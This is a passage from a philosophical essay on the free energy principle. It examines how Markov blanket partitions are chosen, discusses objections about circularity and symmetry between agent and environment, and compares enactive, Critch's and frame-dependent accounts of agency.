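People naturally see the cradle either as one swinging object or as two that take turns, and each result matches one of these views. A method based only on the forces between the balls found a single object centred on the middle ball, however many balls were swinging. The result for the fuse shows that a moving flame can have a boundary even though the burning material keeps changing. In some runs, the algorithm labelled the burnt part of the fuse as the object instead, but those runs scored worse.

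The Lorenz system shows how much the labels depend on the procedure. Friston gives each of its three variables a different label. Beck and Ramstead give all three the same label at any one moment, and that label changes as the system moves.

The fourth system was a simulation of particles that gather into a cell-like shape with a nucleus and a membrane. Beck and Ramstead allowed for up to 11 objects, and the algorithm used five: the initial disordered particles, a simple membrane, a more complex membrane, a loose nucleus and a tight nucleus. Some of these are the same part at different stages, such as the membrane, which got a new label when it grew rotating structures like flagella.

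Beck and Ramstead mention in their theoretical section that a boundary can have active and sensory parts, but the algorithm has only one label for the whole boundary. The flow equations forbid four influences, and the algorithm rules out only the two between the object and the environment. It doesn't rule out the other two, from external to active states and from internal to sensory states, whose absence distinguishes the two parts of the boundary. The algorithm can therefore help to find an agent's boundary, but researchers would need another step to find the agent's actions.

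Beck and Ramstead also warn that this version can't make reliable predictions. It assumes linear dynamics, so it treats nonlinear behaviour as noise. It also assumes that the hidden variables don't affect how the labels change, so without new observations the labels soon become uncertain. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* discusses Beck and Ramstead's derivation of the free energy principle, but the designer still assigns the labels for its own robots.

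### What the researchers supply

Each procedure needs some information before it can assign any labels, and each assumes that something about the system stays the same:

| Procedure | What researchers choose | What stays the same | Separates active from sensory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot design | all the labels | the labels | yes |
| Simulated soup | eight internal subsystems, the kind of influence, the time window | the links over the last 256 seconds | yes |
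| Models of neurons | the equations and which neuron or network to study | the equations | yes |
| Brain scans | the number of internal states, the distance limit, the evidence threshold | the influences throughout the scans | yes |
| Dynamic detection | the maximum number of objects, the number of hidden variables, linear dynamics | the equations, but not the labels | no |

The distance limit for the brain scans has some support from the data, because models with only local connections, up to about 18 mm, explained the scans best. The number of internal states has no such support. Beck and Ramstead's method needs less information about the interior, since it can leave some of the permitted objects unused, but it is used to answer a less detailed question.

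None of these studies tests a procedure against a known division between control and computation. The robots have a known division because their designer chose it. The soup, the cradle, the fuse and the Lorenz system have no separate controller to find, and the brain scans have no accompanying muscle recordings to compare with the active states. The thermostat comes closest to such a test, but Friston's 2013 procedure finds the heater only if we specify the right number of internal variables.

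A robot could provide a better test. Researchers could record its motor commands, sensor readings and planning variables, remove their names and see whether a procedure labels the commands as active and the planning variables as internal. They could then check the labels by changing one variable at a time in the robot's software while holding the others fixed. A planning variable should affect the motors only when the researchers let the motor commands change too.

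## Does the partition presuppose the agent?

Every procedure for labelling active and internal states starts with a choice by researchers, such as which neuron to study or how many internal variables to look for. Critics suspect that this choice already presupposes the agent the theory is supposed to describe. They object that the definitions are circular, that too many boundaries satisfy them, and that they can't be used to distinguish an agent from its surroundings.

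### Are the definitions circular?

The theory defines the four kinds of states in terms of each other. Internal states don't directly influence external or sensory states, and external states don't directly influence internal or active states. These definitions are circular only in the way that the equations x + y = 3 and x − y = 1 are. Neither equation alone determines x or y, but we can check that x = 2 and y = 1 satisfy both. In the same way, we can check a proposed labelling of the states against the flow equations without knowing what an agent is.

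The difference is that the flow equations usually have many solutions. Bruineberg and colleagues show the trouble this causes with a network for the knee-jerk reflex:

- doctor's intention → hammer → spinal neurons → leg movement
- patient's intention → brain's command → spinal neurons
- someone else's kick → leg movement

Suppose we choose the brain's command as the internal state. Its blanket of parents, children and co-parents then consists of the patient's intention, the spinal neurons and the hammer, which is included because it also causes activity in the spinal neurons. If we start from the spinal neurons instead, the other person's kick is in the blanket for the same reason. The network doesn't distinguish causes that belong to the patient from outside causes with the same effect.

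The flow equations also allow the hammer to be part of the particle. In one such particle, the patient's intention and the brain's command are internal, the spinal neurons are active and the hammer is sensory. In a larger one, with no sensory states, the doctor's intention and the hammer are internal too, so doctor and patient are a single thing that moves a leg. We reject these labellings because we already know where the patient's body ends. Using that knowledge isn't circular, because it doesn't come from the labels.

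### Too many boundaries

The flow equations allow 30 labellings of the five-variable thermostat with at least one internal and one external state. The room is external in 7 of them, internal in 7 and part of the blanket in the other 16. The partition is ambiguous for living things too. Bruineberg and colleagues point out that half a cell can have a blanket just as a whole cell can, so having a blanket doesn't explain why biologists study whole cells.

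One reply is that a real thing has to last. Older versions of the theory require the probabilities of a thing's states to settle into a steady state, which excludes a puff of smoke that soon disperses. But this doesn't help us choose between boundaries within something that does last. The thermostat and its room settle into a steady state together, so all 30 labellings meet this requirement.

The cybernetician Ross Ashby described this situation in 1962, and *Laying down a forking path* (Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer, 2022) compares his passage with Friston's argument. Ashby imagined letting a large system settle, then splitting it in two and calling one part the organism and the other the environment. The "organism" will be good at surviving disturbances from the "environment". His procedure doesn't specify which part should get which name. Friston and colleagues also can't give the steady-state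 reply in *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things*, because they no longer assume a steady state there.

Another reply is to prefer the labelling that gives the simplest adequate account of the data. Researchers already compare statistical models this way, rewarding accuracy and penalising complexity. But the result depends on what they measured. In the knee-jerk network, an arrow runs straight from the doctor's intention to the hammer, leaving out the doctor's arm muscles. This is reasonable if the data contain only intentions and taps, but if they also contained recordings from the arm, a better model might include the muscles. Similarly, fMRI data are too coarse to show the boundary of a single neuron.

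We also can't use simplicity to decide which side of a boundary is the agent. Swapping the two sides' labels leaves the equations and their predictions unchanged, so both versions are equally simple and accurate.

### Exchanging the agent and the world

To see how the exchange works, give every variable a new label, marked with a star:

| Old label | New label |
|---|---|
| external η | internal μ* |
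| sensory s | active a* |
| active a | sensory s* |
| internal μ | external η* |

Leaving out the noise, the four flow equations become:

- η′ = f_η(η, s, a) → μ*′ = f_η(μ*, a*, s*)
- s′ = f_s(η, s, a) → a*′ = f_s(μ*, a*, s*)
- a′ = f_a(s, a, μ) → s*′ = f_a(a*, s*, η*)
- μ′ = f_μ(s, a, μ) → η*′ = f_μ(a*, s*, η*)

If we swap "internal" with "external" and "active" with "sensory", the new labels obey the same rule as the old ones. The new external states don't appear in the flows of the new active and internal states, and the new internal states don't appear in the flows of the new external and sensory states. When you push a door, the tension in your muscles is an active state for you and a sensory state for the rest of the world. When light from the door reaches your eye, your retina's response is a sensory state for you and an active state for the world. The swap also turns the line between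 your active and internal states into the line between the world's sensory and external states.

Bruineberg and colleagues note that two of the missing arrows, from internal to sensory states and from external to active states, make the coupling of agent and environment asymmetric. But swapping internal with external states, and sensory with active states, turns each of these arrows into the other. We can therefore use them to distinguish inward from outward influence only after we have chosen which side is the inside.

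Some of the theory's supporters accept this. In *Modelling ourselves*, Pezzulo and Sims (2021) say that internal states appear to model external states "and vice versa", and that each of two coupled pendulums can be described as a model of the other. They look to planning to distinguish agents from pendulums, which can synchronise but can't select which pendulum to synchronise with. This is a plausible place to look, but the flow equations have the same form for both sides, so we have to discover whether one side can plan by studying what it does.

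### Does noise break the symmetry?

Friston and colleagues propose that a physical difference breaks the symmetry between the inside and the outside of a particle. If the noise in a particle is negligible, its sensory path determines its active and internal paths. They show that such a particle looks as if it is seeking out the sensations that are usual for it and reducing its uncertainty about their causes. Noisy surroundings don't look like this, because what the particle does to them doesn't determine what they do next.

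This does distinguish the two labellings. The noise terms swap along with the variables, so the quiet side is internal under one labelling and external under the other. But the quiet side need not be the agent.

A planet's velocity is a sensory state because the pull of its star changes it. The planet's position is an active state because it depends directly only on the planet's velocity and affects the star's motion. The temperature deep in the planet's core can be an internal state. Friston and colleagues say that all macroscopic particles are arguably conservative, because their random fluctuations average out. The average of N independent fluctuations is smaller than a single one by a factor of √N. For the Earth, with about 10⁵⁰ atoms, that factor is about 10²⁵.

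If the planet's surroundings are a cloud of drifting dust, the planet is the less noisy side. If they are a star instead, both sides have little noise, so noise doesn't single out either one. The proposed difference fits the planet in dust better than it fits a bacterium, one of the theory's usual examples of a living thing. A bacterium may contain only a few copies of some proteins, which makes its chemistry noisy, and collisions with water molecules turn it off course within seconds.

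When two people, Anna and Ben, are talking, Anna's hearing is sensory for her, her speech is active and Ben is external. For Ben, the roles are reversed. If we treat people as large bodies whose fluctuations average out, neither side is noisy. If we count the unpredictability of what people say as noise, both sides are noisy. Either way, the symmetry between them is unbroken, although both are agents. If Ben gets drunk and his remarks become erratic, he becomes the noisier side, but he is still an agent.

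A difference in noise is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for agency. Friston and colleagues don't define agency by noise alone, since they reserve apparent agency for strange particles, which have to infer their own actions. But the thermostat's wiring can meet that requirement too.

### Pearl blankets and Friston blankets

The three charges matter most if a Markov blanket is supposed to be a boundary in the world. Bruineberg and colleagues argue that the free energy literature uses the term for two things. One of these, the Pearl blanket, is part of a statistical model. For example, a neuroscientist might draw a network that connects mental processes to the signals in a brain scanner, and use a blanket to work out which variables a calculation can ignore. This blanket is a tool that nobody expects to find in the brain. Bruineberg and colleagues call this use "inference with a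 model".

A Friston blanket is supposed to be a real boundary between an agent and its environment. The network represents both, and one part of it is said to infer the state of the other. Bruineberg and colleagues call this "inference within a model". They object that writers justify Friston blankets with the mathematics of Pearl blankets, which doesn't involve agents.

They find this shift within single papers. In a 2018 paper, Allen and Friston wrote that a boundary "can be described as a Markov blanket". On the next page, they wrote that a system's existence depends on conserving its boundary, "known technically as a Markov blanket". In 2019, Ramstead and others wrote that they were letting biological systems "carve out their own boundaries", but later in the same paper they wrote of "placing our Markov blanket around Homo sapiens". If researchers place the blanket, its position can't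 be evidence of where the system put its own boundary.

Some cognitive scientists who commented on the paper went further, objecting that researchers have drawn blankets around neurons, eyes, brains and whole organisms, and that this flexibility hides a gap in the theory's account of action. An agent has to distinguish what it causes from what would have happened anyway. If you see a light come on, you may conclude that someone else is at home, but you shouldn't if you turned it on yourself. Rats make a similar distinction. They look for food when they hear a sound they associate with it, but less so when they caused the sound by pressing a lever.

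The commentators argue that an agent can learn from its actions only if it represents them as coming from outside the system it is learning about. They conclude that the blankets relevant to thinking are those in an agent's own model of itself and the world. This view would give "action" a clearer meaning than the flow equations do, but it applies only to agents that have such a model. A strange particle meets part of the requirement because it has beliefs about its own actions, but it would also need to treat pressing a lever differently from merely learning that the lever moved.

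In *Markov blankets as boundary conditions*, a reply to Bruineberg and colleagues, Sánchez-Cañizares (2022) argues that blankets need not be mere tools. He argues that whether they are real depends on how physics distinguishes any system from its environment, which in turn requires a realist view of science. He thus defends the possibility of Friston blankets, but accepts Bruineberg and colleagues' point that they need support from outside the mathematics.

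*How to determine the boundaries of the mind* goes further, using Markov blankets to propose precise criteria for where the mind ends. It says that these criteria don't beg the question of whether minds extend into the environment, and that they give the mind nested boundaries, which sometimes include objects outside the body. In *Extended predictive minds*, Facchin argues that blankets don't help settle whether minds extend into the environment. The case of Otto and his notebook supports Facchin. The flow equations allow a boundary around Otto alone and one around Otto with his notebook, so we need another reason to call either one the boundary of his mind.

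Someone can accept that influences are real without accepting that agents are. Disconnecting the thermostat's heater can confirm which of its parts influence which, but it can't show that the thermostat is the agent and the room its environment.

### Boundaries that living things make

The enactive approach to the mind starts from how living things maintain themselves. It grew out of the idea of autopoiesis, or self-production, which the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced in the 1970s. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that continually regenerates itself and, in doing so, separates itself from its surroundings. A cell is autopoietic because its chemistry makes the membrane that the chemistry depends on. A crystal also lasts, but it doesn't keep regenerating the processes that formed it.

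Several free energy theorists have described the Markov blanket as a statistical version of such a self-made boundary. Di Paolo and colleagues object that the free energy models assume the blanket, and that no process in the models has to produce it. A living boundary also doesn't have to block every direct influence. Gravity and ionising radiation reach the interior of a cell directly, and the cell can survive both. Under the flow equations, any interior variable that radiation changes directly would have to be sensory.

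Their main objection is that a system in a steady state can't have a history in the way an organism does. An organism heading for trouble can change how it interacts with its environment, and then the old description no longer fits. An infant who learns to walk coordinates its muscles in new ways, and a caterpillar turns into an animal with different parts. Di Paolo and colleagues argue that such changes can alter the variables themselves and the laws that connect them. A system in a steady state has fixed probabilities for all its states, so it can't change in this way.

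They consider two replies. The first treats a whole life as a single steady state, with shorter routines inside it. But then everything a person does would be statistically routine, including learning to drive for the first time. The second treats a life as a series of temporary steady states. This allows new routines, but it leaves out how the organism gets from one steady state to the next, which is what enactivists want to explain.

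The path version of the theory offers a better reply because it doesn't need a steady state. It still assumes that the flow stays the same over the period in question. It can also include some of the changes that enactivists have in mind. For example, the brain's control of the inner ear changes how strongly the ear responds to sound, and that control is an active state in the flow equations. But the control has to be on the list of variables from the start. If a bacterium takes up a gene from another bacterium and grows a new kind of receptor, someone has to write new equations. Di Paolo and colleagues say they haven't proved that future versions of the theory couldn't deal with such cases.

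Enactivists hold that agency requires an asymmetry between an agent and its environment: processes in the agent can change its coupling with the environment in ways that help it survive. The survival condition is needed because the environment can change the coupling too, as when fog changes what an eye can detect. But this condition brings in a standard of success and failure, which the flow equations lack.

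The enactive approach also suggests a way to choose a particle without using the labels. In a living network, each process needs others to keep going, so we can stop one and see whether the rest fail. A thermostat's sensor and circuit can work for years after we disconnect its heater, but if a bacterium stops making membrane, the rest of its chemistry eventually fails. By this test, a whole bacterium is a better choice of particle than half of one. We still need the flow equations to sort the bacterium's variables into active and internal.

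### Critch's boundaries

The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch has proposed a definition of living systems that resembles the free energy partition but uses separate mathematics. He wants a definition of boundaries that AI systems could respect, including the boundary of humanity as a whole. He divides the state of the world at each time step into four parts:

- the viscera V, or interior
- the active boundary A, which the viscera mainly control
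- the passive boundary P, which the environment mainly controls
- the environment E

Two quantities measure how well the boundary separates the interior from the environment. Infiltration is the information that E gives about the next V and A, given the present V, A and P. Exfiltration is the information that V gives about the next P and E, given the present A, P and E. If both are zero, the four influences that the flow equations forbid are also absent here.

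Critch allows leaks between inside and outside as long as they are small. If a coin toss outside directly sets a two-valued switch inside, the infiltration, or inward leak, is 1 bit. If the coin's influence makes the switch match it only 55% of the time, the infiltration is about 0.007 bits.

The line between A and V has the same weakness as the line between active and internal states. Suppose we move a variable from the viscera to the active boundary. Infiltration stays the same, because its definition always takes V and A together. Exfiltration can't rise. If the variable is v and the remaining viscera are V₁, the chain rule for information gives

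old exfiltration = information from v + new exfiltration

where the new exfiltration is what V₁ adds once we know v. Information is never negative, so the new exfiltration is at most as large as the old one. Critch's two measures therefore never count against calling more of the interior active. His requirement that the viscera mainly control A doesn't always help, because they may control the variable we moved as well. An early reader suggested defining the active part as the smallest one that carries all the information flowing out of the viscera. This is close to the convention of keeping the active set as small as possible.

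Critch also requires the system to make decisions that preserve its defining properties, including this one. The definition refers to itself but isn't empty, just as the equation x = 1 + x/2 has x on both sides and still has the solution x = 2. To apply the definition, we look for a rule that predicts the next V and A from the present V, A and P, and check whether it keeps predicting them well. The definition allows a boundary to open without being violated. For example, two paramecia, which are single-celled organisms, can let each other in to exchange DNA, as long as each opens according to its own rule.

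But the requirement is a weak test of agency. Any rule with the right inputs and outputs counts as a decision rule, however simple, so even a rock could meet the requirement, because its behaviour is easy to predict. Critch also gives the environment a matching "situation rule", which predicts the next P and E from the present A, P and E, so the agent and environment can again swap roles. His account takes the division into four parts and the length of a time step as given, then measures how good the division is.

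### Agency relative to a frame

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) accepts that someone has to choose, and makes the choice part of what agency is. It argues that whether a system is an agent depends on a reference frame, a set of arbitrary commitments, and that four properties agents are supposed to have all depend on this frame. One is individuality, since nearly all agents have several plausible boundaries. Another is being the source of one's own actions, which depends on the choice of causal variables, because a causal model may contain an agent with one plausible set of variables but not with another.

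The thermostat, for example, is a particle in its original variables, but not if we replace the heater's output with the sum of that output and both voltages.

But some facts stay the same whichever frame we choose. A passenger sitting in a train can be moving at 0 km/h relative to the train and 100 km/h relative to the track. Both speeds are correct, and the distance to the next seat is the same in both frames. Similarly, the heat that reaches the room from the thermostat's heating system is the same in either set of variables. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* calls the commitments arbitrary, but some are easier to defend than others. For instance, the thermostat's original variables describe parts that an engineer can change separately.

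### Vicious circles and ordinary relativity

All these accounts need something before they can say what is acting:

| Account | What it takes as given | What it then provides |
|---|---|---|
| Flow equations | the variables and the particle | which variables must be active |
| Enactive approach | the processes and what each depends on | which network sustains itself |
| Critch's boundaries | a division into four parts and a time step | how much the boundary leaks |
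| Frame-dependence | a reference frame | whether the system is an agent in that frame |

A classification can need a starting point without being viciously circular. A shipment of wine from France to Spain is an export for France and an import for Spain. Classifying it requires knowing where the border is, but treaties fix the border, and the classification is then a matter of fact. The circle would be vicious if the only way to find the border were to look for the line that exports cross.

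The free energy partition works the same way. A biologist can pick out a bacterium because its processes fail without each other, and then discover that the rotation of its flagella directly moves the water. The biologist needs to have chosen the bacterium to call the rotation active, but didn't need that label to choose it. Another biologist can study a whole colony and label some of the same variables differently without contradicting the first.

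If the only reason for drawing the Markov blanket along the edge of the nervous system were that the nervous system is the agent, it would be viciously circular to use the blanket's position to argue that the nervous system is the agent. Hohwy avoids this with a separate rule, which ranks possible agents by how well each keeps itself within a limited range of states.
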